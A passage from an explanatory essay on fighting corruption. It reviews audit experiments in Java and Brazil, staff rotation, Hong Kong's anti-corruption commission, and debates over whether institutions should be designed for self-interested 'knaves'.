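He also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. In some villages he sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the team had to account for the money, and attendance rose by about 40 per cent. Theft of wages fell, but theft of materials, which made up most of the cost, did not. Workers have more reason to expose stolen wages, which they may get back, than missing gravel, because everyone shares the benefit of a slightly better road. Anonymous comment forms reduced theft only when schools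 handed them out. Neighbourhood heads seem to have given them to people likely to comment favourably on the project.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined this experiment and found that villagers' participation reduced theft considerably where no audit was planned, but had no effect where one was. They argue that a credible audit makes people less inclined to keep watch themselves. If they are right, combining two safeguards may achieve little more than using one.

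Olken warned that his results covered a single round of audits. If the same auditors kept coming back, villages might learn how to bribe them.

### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities to audit through public draws held alongside the national lottery. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two in each place, examining accounts and inspecting building work, and the government published their reports. By early 2015 they had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

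*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) uses these repeat audits to test whether the effect of an audit lasts. It compares municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had been audited before. Because the lottery had picked both groups, any difference should come from the earlier audit. Corruption was about 8 per cent lower in the municipalities with a previous audit.

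This effect is smaller than in Java, where theft fell by about 30 per cent, but the two results are not directly comparable because the Javanese villages knew that an audit was coming, while the Brazilian mayors only knew that one had happened. In an earlier draft, Avis and colleagues estimated that fear of legal consequences explained 72 per cent of the reduction. They found no sign that mayors had learned to hide corruption better. Mayors also seem to have learned from each other, since municipalities with local media reduced their corruption by 7.5 per cent for each additional neighbour audited. Ordinary mismanagement did not fall.

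Audits do not always reduce corruption for long. Avis and colleagues cite a study of Puerto Rico by Gustavo Bobonis, Luis Cámara Fuertes and Rainer Schwabe, which found that audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption, but that it had returned by later audits. Politicians in Puerto Rico could anticipate the audits, unlike those in Brazil.

Audits can also reduce corruption and still leave the public worse off. In *Is Corruption Good for Your Health?* (2016), Guilherme Lichand, Marcos Lopes and Marcelo Medeiros found that Brazil's programme reduced corruption in health spending, but that hospital beds and vaccination rates declined too. Officials had apparently bought much less, either because they could no longer take a share or because they were afraid of making a mistake in the paperwork. (A later section discusses what surveillance does to people's own motivation.)

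### Moving officials around

Rotating staff may prevent the corruption that can develop when auditors and officials get to know the people they deal with. In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of staff in posts where corruption was a risk. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) tested the idea with a bribery game in which half the players acted as firms and half as public officials, although the instructions never mentioned bribery.

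In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, an invented currency that the players later exchanged for real money. The official received three times whatever the firm paid. She then made either an honest decision or one that favoured the firm and cost each of the 16 other players 3 talers. Each accepted bribe had a 0.3 per cent chance of being discovered, and if it was, the firm and the official lost everything they had earned. The table shows what happened if the firm offered 6 talers and nobody discovered it.

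| | Firm gets | Official gets | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No bribe, honest decision** | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| **Bribe, official favours the firm** | 48 | 48 | −3 |
| **Bribe, official keeps it and decides honestly** | 28 | 54 | 0 |

An official does best in any single round by taking the bribe and doing nothing in return. She has a reason to return the favour only if she hopes for another bribe from the same firm, and a firm that expects to be cheated has little reason to pay. Rotation removes the prospect of another bribe from that firm. Abbink found that the average offer was 1.65 talers when the computer paired players afresh in every round, compared with 2.93 when the same pairs stayed together. Officials made the harmful decision in 14 per cent of rounds with new pairs and 43 per cent with fixed pairs.

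Later experiments mostly agree that staff rotation reduces corruption among officials, but agree less about its effect on firms. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries did favours in return for bribes less often when rotation paired them with strangers, and German firms offered fewer bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, where officials had committed themselves to returning favours, firms offered bribes just as often under rotation, but officials accepted fewer of them.

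Abbink did not measure the drawbacks of rotation, which include training people for new jobs and losing what they knew about the old ones. His game also left out the person who decides who moves where. In the early 1980s Robert Wade described how irrigation engineers in southern India paid their superiors for postings to lucrative districts and recovered the money from farmers and contractors. The state transferred engineers often, which gave superiors a regular supply of postings to sell.

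Customs services commonly rotate staff between posts. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, some developing countries may lose 30 per cent or more of their customs revenue to corruption. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendar, Fernandes, Raballand and Rijkers, 2023) examines a related safeguard at Madagascar's main port, where a computer was supposed to assign shipments to inspectors at random. Somebody was steering risky shipments to particular inspectors, who cleared them quickly. When an outside company took over the assignments, the steering stopped until the people involved found another way to do it.

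### Hong Kong

By the early 1970s the Hong Kong police ran a system of organised bribery much like the New York "pad". Gambling dens, drug dealers and street traders paid the police to leave them alone, and officers shared out the money. An official inquiry recorded a saying that a new policeman could get on the bus or run beside it, but should never stand in front of it, meaning that he could join in the bribery or ignore it, but should not try to stop it.

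The police were also responsible for investigating corruption. In June 1973 Peter Godber, a chief superintendent who could not explain how he came to have more than HK$4 million, used his police pass to get through the airport and fled to Britain. Crowds demanded his return, and the governor, Murray MacLehose, decided that the public would never trust the police to investigate themselves.

The Independent Commission Against Corruption opened in February 1974 and reported directly to the governor. One department investigated suspects. Another looked for government procedures that invited bribery, such as permit applications that took months unless somebody paid. A third worked in schools and neighbourhoods to persuade people to report what they knew. Investigators could also use a 1971 law that required officials living beyond their salaries to explain where the money came from. Godber was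 back in Hong Kong by early 1975, and a court jailed him for four years.

By 1977 the commission was breaking up whole syndicates. So many officers had taken money that much of the force had reason to be afraid. On 28 October thousands of officers protested, and some broke into the commission's offices and attacked its staff. MacLehose feared losing control of the police, so on 5 November he announced that the commission would not normally pursue offences from before 1 January 1977, with exceptions for especially serious crimes and for people already facing arrest. When some officers demanded a full amnesty, he refused, and the legislature made it easier to dismiss police who disobeyed orders. The next year the government forced out more than 100 officers.

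The amnesty may have helped to end the system, although it let guilty officers keep their money and many people regarded it as a surrender. While the commission could still prosecute old offences, an officer who had taken bribes for ten years needed to keep the syndicate going, because he would go to prison if it was exposed. After the amnesty, he was safe as long as he stopped taking bribes. *Corruption by Design* (2004), by the political scientist Melanie Manion, describes Hong Kong as having moved from one stable state, in which people expected officials to be corrupt, to another, in which they expected them to be honest.

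We can't tell from a single case how much of this the commission achieved. Hong Kong also legalised off-course betting on horses at about the same time, which took business from the illegal bookmakers who had been paying the police. But organised bribery never returned on the old scale, and few reformed police forces have avoided such a return.

Dozens of countries have since set up commissions of their own, often with disappointing results. Kenya's High Court ruled its anti-corruption authority unconstitutional in 2000. In Nigeria, Nuhu Ribadu lost his post as head of the financial crimes commission within weeks of charging a powerful former governor in 2007. Indonesia's commission won convictions against ministers and members of parliament for years, until parliament weakened its independence in 2019. In South Africa, at least ten agencies had a role in fighting corruption. *Grappling with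 the "real politics" of systemic corruption* (Marquette and Peiffer, 2018) cites research arguing that politicians kept this confusing arrangement because it suited them.

These countries found it easier to copy Hong Kong's commission than the conditions it worked under. The commission had plenty of money, courts that would convict, and a small territory to cover. Most importantly, the governor owed his job to London, so he did not need the support of the police or of the businesses that paid them. An elected president may depend on the people a commission ought to investigate. Even a capable commission will also enforce bad laws. In 2021, after Hong Kong made it a crime to urge people to cast blank votes, the commission sought the arrest of pro-democracy politicians abroad for doing so.

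### When nobody has a reason to enforce the rules

Economists often describe corruption as a principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a mayor, delegates a task to an agent, such as a clerk in the planning office. The clerk has interests of his own, and the mayor can't see everything he does. The usual advice is therefore to watch officials more closely, give them less discretion and punish them more severely.

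Persson, Rothstein and Teorell (2013), in *Why Anticorruption Reform Fails*, argue from interviews in Kenya and Uganda that this advice assumes the person in charge is honest. Where corruption is widespread, the mayor may be taking a share of the clerk's bribes. A citizen who complains may lose the permit she needs, and a politician who enforces the law may lose his allies. All of them may hate corruption, as the Greek managers did, but anyone who acted alone would suffer for it and change almost nothing. Persson and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because everyone would gain if they all changed but nobody gains by going first. Hiring more inspectors then only increases the number of officials who expect bribes.

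*Fighting Systemic Corruption* (Rothstein, 2018) recommends an indirect strategy. A critic writing on the Global Anticorruption Blog (*Three Reasons Anticorruption Academics Fail*, 2021) describes this as building a state that gives citizens what they expect, such as security, roads, education and appointment on merit. The critic replies that leaders who are too corrupt to supervise their officials have no obvious reason to build schools either. He also thinks Rothstein underestimates how many people in corrupt governments want reform, and cites moments of support for reform within governments in countries including Ukraine, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria.

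Marquette and Peiffer object that the principal–agent and collective-action theories are compatible. Principal–agent theory assumes only that principals have interests, so it can explain a mayor who ignores bribery because he profits from it. Research on collective action also finds that people cooperate more when they can monitor one another, so both theories support supervision as a remedy. Marquette and Peiffer also criticise both sides for treating corruption only as a problem, when many people use it to solve problems of their own. A mother whose clinic has run out of medicine may get some by paying a nurse, and a president without much tax revenue may keep the peace by handing out jobs. Reformers who take these things away need to offer something in their place. Persson and colleagues reply in *Getting the basic nature of systemic corruption right* (2019) that this view adds little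 new and risks giving corrupt elites an excuse to carry on.

The disagreement matters most when deciding how large the first step should be. Some reformers argue that if corruption sustains itself, small measures are useless and only a "big bang" can work. In the office of 100 people discussed earlier, a cheat gains £40 a month by padding his expenses but loses £1 for each honest colleague. If all 100 are cheating, an outside audit that costs a cheat £30 a month on average will change nothing, because cheating still pays. An audit that costs him £41 will stop everybody. The office could then end the audits, because anyone who cheated would have 99 honest colleagues and would lose money.

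*Corruption as a Self-Reinforcing Trap* (Stephenson, 2020) argues that even if corruption is self-reinforcing, it does not follow that ending it needs a big bang. As an illustration, suppose that the employee with the least to gain from padding makes £2 a month from it, the next makes £4, and so on up to £200.

| Average monthly cost of the audit to a cheat | Stop because of the audit alone | Stop in total |
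|---|---|---|
| **£10** | 4 | 8 |
| **£20** | 9 | 18 |
| **£40** | 19 | 38 |

The £10 audit stops the first four employees directly. Each remaining cheat then has four honest colleagues to worry about, which stops the fifth, who gains £10 from cheating but now risks £14. By the end, eight have stopped, so the mechanism that kept corruption going has doubled the effect of a small reform. This version seems more realistic because real offices probably contain people with different temptations, although it still leaves 92 cheats after the first step.

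Georgia is the best-known example of "big bang" reform. In 2004 its new government dismissed the entire traffic police, about 16,000 people, and replaced them with a smaller and better-paid force. Surveys a few years later found that hardly any drivers were paying bribes. Since the people, the pay and the supervision all changed at once, nobody can say which change reduced the bribery. A government with the power to do this can also misuse it, and in 2012 videos of guards torturing prisoners helped to bring down Georgia's government. Kupatadze (2013) warns in *Moving away from corrupt equilibrium* that corrupt interests may hijack a reform.

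The audit studies count against the strongest version of Persson and colleagues' argument, because supervision reduced theft in Java, where corruption was common and the auditors might have taken bribes. But in each successful case, somebody outside the local system wanted the rules enforced. The World Bank was paying for the Javanese roads, Brazil's auditors came from the federal government and had won their jobs in competitive exams, and Hong Kong had its governor. Stricter supervision is good advice for places that have such an outsider, but Persson and colleagues are right that it doesn't help other places find one.

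### Abbeys that lasted for centuries

Hong Kong's commission is about fifty years old, and the audit studies cover much shorter periods. Katja Rost, Emil Inauen, Margit Osterloh and Bruno Frey studied a longer record in *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (2010). They collected the dates of every Benedictine abbey that had existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, and the reason each one closed.

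The abbeys lasted almost 500 years on average. Only about a quarter closed because of internal failures such as mismanagement or a collapse of discipline. The rest closed because of outside events, such as the Reformation or the German states' seizure of Church property in 1803. Very roughly, five in every 100 abbeys failed from within per century.

Rost and her co-authors attribute this record to the way the abbeys governed themselves. The monks elected their abbot. Under the sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict, he had to consult the whole community on important matters, because Benedict believed that God often shows the better course to the youngest. New members spent a year on trial while the others read them the Rule, so that both sides knew what they were agreeing to. Every few years, monks from other abbeys inspected the abbey and spoke to its members individually, a practice called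 visitation. Benedict also planned for an organisation of corrupt individuals. If a whole community chose an abbot who would tolerate its vices, the local bishop or neighbouring abbots were to overrule the election.

These safeguards complement each other. Elected leaders answer to people who know them well but may share their faults. Visitors are less likely to share those faults. The visitors were also monks, so they understood what they saw, which partly avoids the problem Thompson raised, that the best-informed overseers tend to be insiders.

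The study can't show that the safeguards caused the long lives, however, because nearly all the abbeys followed the same Rule and it has no comparison group that didn't. Abbeys also had other advantages: many owned large estates and had no competitors that could put them out of business, and their abbots had no legitimate children to inherit the property. The study may also underestimate the share that failed from within. An abbey that a prince dissolved in 1803 might have collapsed on its own in 1850, and rulers who wanted monastic land had reason to exaggerate the monks' vices, so it can be hard to tell which closures had outside causes.

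Survival is also a poor measure of goodness. An abbey could last for centuries while living off the labour of serfs or neglecting the poor, and the study did not measure how well the monks prayed, taught or treated anyone. Rost and her co-authors acknowledge some dangers of monastic government, including groupthink and dictatorial abbots.

Ettal Abbey, in the Bavarian Alps, dates from 1330. In 2010, the year the study appeared, former pupils of its boarding school reported abuse, and a special investigator concluded that monks had beaten or sexually abused more than a hundred children over several decades. The monks had elected their abbots throughout that time, and the abbey stayed open after the investigation.

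## Should institutions be designed as if their members were bad?

Benedict wrote his Rule for monks who gave up their property and vowed obedience, yet he planned for the possibility that a community would elect a corrupt abbot. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that people who design governments should be even more suspicious. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he endorsed the maxim that "every man ought to be supposed a knave", meaning someone who cares only about his own interests. Hume argued that without this principle, people would have only their rulers' goodwill to rely on, which he considered no protection.

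Hume called the maxim that every man must be supposed a knave "true in politics" but "false in fact", and gave two reasons why it could be both. Concern for their honour keeps most people honest in private life, but a politician who cheats for his party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore everyone else. An assembly also decides by majority vote, so if 51 of its 100 members follow their own interests, its decisions may be the same as if all 100 did.

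### The argument for suspicion

James Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), applied similar reasoning to the proposed US Constitution. Elections are the main control on a government, he wrote, but experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He wanted each branch of government to have the power to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so. A senator who enjoys being important will oppose a president who tries to take over the Senate's powers, even if he cares nothing for anyone's liberty. For the same reason, Madison thought each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing and paying the members of the others. He allowed an exception for choosing judges, because they need special qualifications and because they keep their posts permanently, so they soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

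Immanuel Kant argued in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even "a race of devils" could organise a state, provided they were intelligent. He was replying to people who said that a republic could work only for a nation of angels. Each devil wants laws that protect him from the others, but secretly wants to exempt himself. A well-designed constitution sets these wishes for exemption against each other, so that the devils behave in public as if they did not have them. A person could therefore be a good citizen without being morally good. Kant also thought that a good constitution produces good morals, not the other way round.

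The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed a modern defence of the principle in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They compare a constitution to a building contract. A woman who hires a builder she trusts may still ask a lawyer to draw up a contract. The lawyer will write it as if the builder were a rogue, because she will need it only if he turns out to be one. The argument for the knave principle can then run as follows:

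1. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which office-holders will be honest.
2. An office-holder who is worse than average does more harm than an equally unusual good one prevents.
3. Rules that restrain dishonest office-holders cost little when the office-holders are honest.
4. Therefore institutions should have rules that would restrain dishonest office-holders, even if most are honest.

Brennan and Buchanan support premise 2 with the economics of monopoly. Suppose a town official sells market-stall permits that cost the town £20 each to issue. At a fee of £20, 80 traders buy a permit, and each £1 increase reduces the number of buyers by one. An honest official charges £20. A greedy official who pockets the difference between the fee and the cost charges £60, which makes him the most money.

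| Official | Fee | Traders who give up | Benefit those traders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | £20 | 0 | £0 |
| **Halfway between** | £40 | 20 | £200 |
| **Greedy** | £60 | 40 | £800 |

As the fee rises, the first trader to give up would have gained little from a stall, but the last would have gained almost £40, so the harm grows faster than the fee. The greedy official does £600 more harm than the average one, while the honest official does only £200 less. If half of officials are honest and half are greedy, the average loss is £400, twice the £200 a council would expect if it planned for an average official.

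This argument supports planning for officials who are worse than average, but not necessarily for the worst imaginable. In this example, the right assumption is an official who charges about £48, because that would cause a loss of £400. Brennan and Buchanan ask only for a bias towards the worst case, and even that is controversial among economists and philosophers who study constitutions. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice* (2015) argues that all the existing arguments for assuming self-interest in constitutional design fail.

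Brennan and Buchanan also think that bad behaviour drives out good. In one of their examples, people who care slightly about each other cooperate only if they expect about 90 per cent of the people they meet to do the same. Power also tends to go to those who want it most, much as a monopoly sold at auction goes to the bidder who expects to exploit it most.

Premise 3 is easier to attack. Brennan and Buchanan admit that strict rules can stop a well-meaning official from doing good. A law requiring a balanced budget might prevent a government from responding to a recession. Fear of auditors may similarly have led honest Brazilian officials to buy too little for their hospitals. Strict rules would do further harm if they made honest people less honest.

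### Can suspicion make honest people worse?

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) argue in *Trusting Constitutions* that a constitution designed for knaves "tends to crowd out civic virtues". Crowding out occurs when rewards, penalties or surveillance weaken people's own moral motivation. This can happen because people feel controlled and no longer need their own reasons for doing what they now have to do anyway, or because they feel that nobody recognises their good intentions.

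On this theory, a rule can also strengthen people's motivation if they see it as supporting them, especially if they helped make it. A rule does more damage when the people who enforce it have a close relationship with those who must obey it, so a nurse might resent a suspicious ward manager more than an equally suspicious inspector from the ministry.

Frey and colleagues tested the theory on taxes in Switzerland's 26 cantons, with data from 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the cantons where citizens decided most through meetings and referendums, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below average, after allowing for differences such as income and tax rates. In those that left most decisions to representatives, it was 4 points above average. Neither the chance of an audit nor the size of the penalty made a statistically significant difference.

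This is weak evidence against the knave principle. People who trust their neighbours may be more willing both to pay their taxes and to govern by referendum. A referendum also restrains politicians, since voters can use it to overrule them. The study therefore suggests that citizens are more honest when they have a say, but it doesn't suggest that removing restraints makes politicians more honest.

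### The day-care fines

The best-known experiment on the subject took place at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay if they were late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000, *A Fine is a Price*) had six randomly chosen centres fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for arriving at least ten minutes late. The fine lasted twelve weeks. The table shows the average weekly number of late arrivals per centre.

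| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with a fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without one** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they did not fall when the centres dropped the fine. Many people conclude that the fine turned an obligation to the teachers into a service that parents could buy. The service was cheap, since babysitters in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time.

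Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so at first they may have feared that a centre would expel a child whose parents were late too often. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was losing 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended. If this is right, some of the parents had been punctual out of caution. The result would then be a reason to avoid small penalties, but not evidence that penalties destroy moral motivation.

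The economist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib, complained that behavioural economists accept intuitive and "sexy" results like this one too readily. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres, and Gneezy and Rustichini arranged for Rubinstein to telephone the managers himself. Late arrivals again rose when the fine was introduced, and rose further when it ended. This time the researchers also had figures for each family, and the increase was larger among families who had often been late before the fine. The fine may therefore have mostly encouraged lateness among parents who already worried least about the teachers.

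The original researchers did this repetition themselves, and other evidence is less favourable. When another team described the day-care situation to people online, the participants said that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would go back to their old habits once it ended. But being punctual in an imaginary day-care centre takes no effort, and people may not know how a fine would affect them.

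### The hidden costs of control

The effect of distrust may be easier to isolate when there is no fine. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld paired students in Zurich, making one the "agent" and the other the "principal". The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent could give points to the principal, who received double the amount given. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the amount up to the agent or require at least 10 points.

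Agents gave up about 23 points on average when the principal left them free to choose, but about 17.5 when the principal set the minimum. A minimum of 5 points had a worse effect, while a minimum of 20 made little difference, because the extra points it forced selfish agents to give roughly offset what the others held back. Many agents said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

*Hidden Costs of Control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) reports four repetitions of the experiment, with 476 participants. Some agents gave less when principals controlled them, but this loss was usually smaller than what the principals gained by controlling the selfish agents. The original finding that control backfires overall is therefore not reliable, although the resentment seems real.

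People also seem to resent some controls less than others. In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that control reduced voluntary effort less if it was not aimed at one particular person, or if it protected something that already belonged to the person imposing it. For example, a shop assistant might take offence if the owner searched only her bag, but not if the owner locked the till.

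The strength of enforcement may matter as well. *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) found in a model and a laboratory experiment that people kept their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was moderate. If the law offers little help, people deal only with partners they trust, so they benefit from being trustworthy. With moderate enforcement, they become less careful about whom they deal with, but the penalties are still too small to deter cheats.

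### Why the same penalty can work or backfire

The economist Samuel Bowles brings much of this research together in *The Moral Economy* (2016). He criticises economists for assuming that incentives don't affect people's morals, so that a designer can add a fine to a sense of duty and get the benefit of both. He argues that people may infer from an incentive that the person who introduced it is greedy or thinks badly of them, or that self-interest is normal in that situation. They may also dislike losing control over their choices.

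One of his examples is Boston's fire department, whose firefighters had unlimited paid sick leave until December 2001. The fire commissioner then limited it to 15 days a year and cut the pay of anyone who took more. About ten times as many firefighters called in sick over that Christmas and New Year as the year before. They may have been protesting rather than losing their sense of duty, but either way the city had fewer firefighters at work.

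Bowles does not think incentives always backfire. In 2002 Ireland introduced a tax of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, and within weeks their use had fallen by more than 90 per cent. The government had publicised the reasons for the tax, and shoppers seem to have taken it as a reminder not to litter the countryside. The day-care centres just posted a notice of the fine for being late. The two cases differ in many other ways, so we can't be sure that the explanation made the difference, but it is hard to see how the size of the charge could have.

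### Knights and knaves

The British economist Julian Le Grand points out that people who design institutions rarely know what motivates the people in them. In *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy* (2003), he uses "knights" for people who want to help others and "knaves" for people who want to help themselves. He argues that Britain's welfare state at first treated its doctors and teachers as knights, and that governments from the 1980s treated them more like knaves. Knaves can easily exploit rules that assume everyone is a knight, but treating everyone as a knave may offend the knights or turn them into knaves.

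Le Grand therefore prefers what he calls robust rules, which give both knights and knaves a reason to do the same thing. His example is a scheme from the 1990s that gave family doctors a budget to pay for their patients' hospital care. They could keep any money they saved, but only to spend on their practice. A knight could buy better equipment for her patients and a knave could have a more comfortable office, so both had a reason to avoid waste.

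But both also had a reason to keep patients out of hospital, including some who needed to go. A doctor who owned her building could also raise its value at public expense. Somebody still has to check what people do with a robust rule, but Le Grand's test is useful because it makes a designer consider how an honest person would react to a rule, which the knave principle leaves out.

### Good laws and good habits

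An older tradition judges laws by the kind of people they produce. Bowles (2005) quotes Aristotle's view that lawgivers aim to make citizens good by "inculcating habits in them", and that a law which doesn't do this is a failure. A defender of strict rules could accept this, since an official who goes twenty years without a chance to take a bribe may get into the habit of honesty. Frey worries that she may instead get into the habit of doing whatever nobody checks.

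Machiavelli agreed with both sides. In his *Discourses on Livy*, written two centuries before Hume's essay, he advised anyone founding a republic to assume that all men are wicked. But he also wrote that good habits need laws to last, and that laws need good habits to be obeyed. In Rome, citizens who wanted high office had to ask the people for it. At first, he claimed, defeat was so shameful that only men who thought themselves worthy would stand, and Rome got good leaders. Later the same electoral law produced bad leaders, because the most powerful men stood and better men were too frightened to oppose them.

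Machiavelli's history is probably too neat, but his example is a convincing objection to Kant. The devils' constitution may work well at first, but they will keep looking for ways around it, and nobody who learns of a loophole will feel obliged to report it to the authorities.

### Who guards the guards?

If an institution trusts nobody, every auditor needs another auditor to watch him, and nobody watches the last one. Madison's solution was to have officials watch each other, so that none goes unwatched. This requires no virtue as long as each official gains by exposing the others, as an opposition party usually does when it exposes a government. But officials can also gain by cooperating. Kant wrote that even a nation of devils could organise a state if they were intelligent, but an intelligent devil serving as prosecutor and another serving as judge would soon notice that each could let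 the other break the law.

Suppose any one of several guards can expose a fraud, and dishonest guards always accept a bribe to keep quiet. The table shows the chance that at least one guard exposes the fraud.

| Share of guards who are honest | One guard | Three guards | Five guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **10 per cent** | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| **50 per cent** | 50% | 88% | 97% |

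Extra guards help a lot even when few guards are honest, but they don't help when none are. These figures also assume that one guard's honesty is unrelated to another's, so five officers from the same corrupt squad may be no better than one.

The main advocates of suspicion relied on some honesty too. Hume noticed that the House of Commons controlled public money and could have used it to take all the king's powers. He thought it held back because the king could offer its members well-paid offices, and because "the honest and disinterested part of the house" would help him defend the constitution. Hume accepted that critics might call the offices corruption. Lessig presumably would, since they made members depend on someone other than the voters. Madison told Virginia's ratifying convention in 1788 that no form of government could keep people secure if they had no virtue.

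### Checks that honest people can accept

The knave principle therefore holds in a weaker form. Institutions need rules that would restrain a dishonest member, because they will eventually have one and may not recognise him. At the housing corporation Rochdale, the board was too close to its director to control him, and the outside regulator did not act on a whistle-blower's warning. The director later received a three-year prison sentence. Herzog and colleagues conclude that effective checks help to sustain moral motivation. Frey (2002), in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*, likewise says that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation while also conveying trust.

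The philosopher Philip Pettit suggests how to combine these aims in *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996). He would design rules primarily for people who are already willing to comply, then add protection against the rest. An institution would first choose its members carefully, then use mild measures that support decent people's reasons for behaving well, such as requiring them to explain their decisions, and keep severe penalties for those who ignore the mild ones. This approach is weak against a clever knave, who may behave well until he has something worth stealing.

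Routine checks can catch a dishonest member without accusing anyone else. In Denmark, employers and banks tell the tax office directly what they pay people. Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, found from random audits that Danes evaded almost no tax on this income, but much more on income that only they reported. Since the reports cover everybody, no taxpayer has reason to take them as an insult.

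Something similar might work in Ruth's office. The office could draw one approved house in 20 by lottery and have a second inspector visit it. The second inspector should come from another town, like the monks who visited Benedictine abbeys, because a colleague from the same office might have approved a few houses by phone himself. Suppose a builder pays £50 for a phone approval, an inspector who is caught loses £5,000 in pay, and a second visit exposes a false report half the time. Each phone approval would then cost an inspector £125 on average, enough to deter even a knave who cares only about money. An honest inspector would lose nothing, and the lottery would not single her out. Putting a tracking device in every inspector's car would probably work less well, because Ruth would probably resent it and a dishonest colleague could park outside a house without going in.
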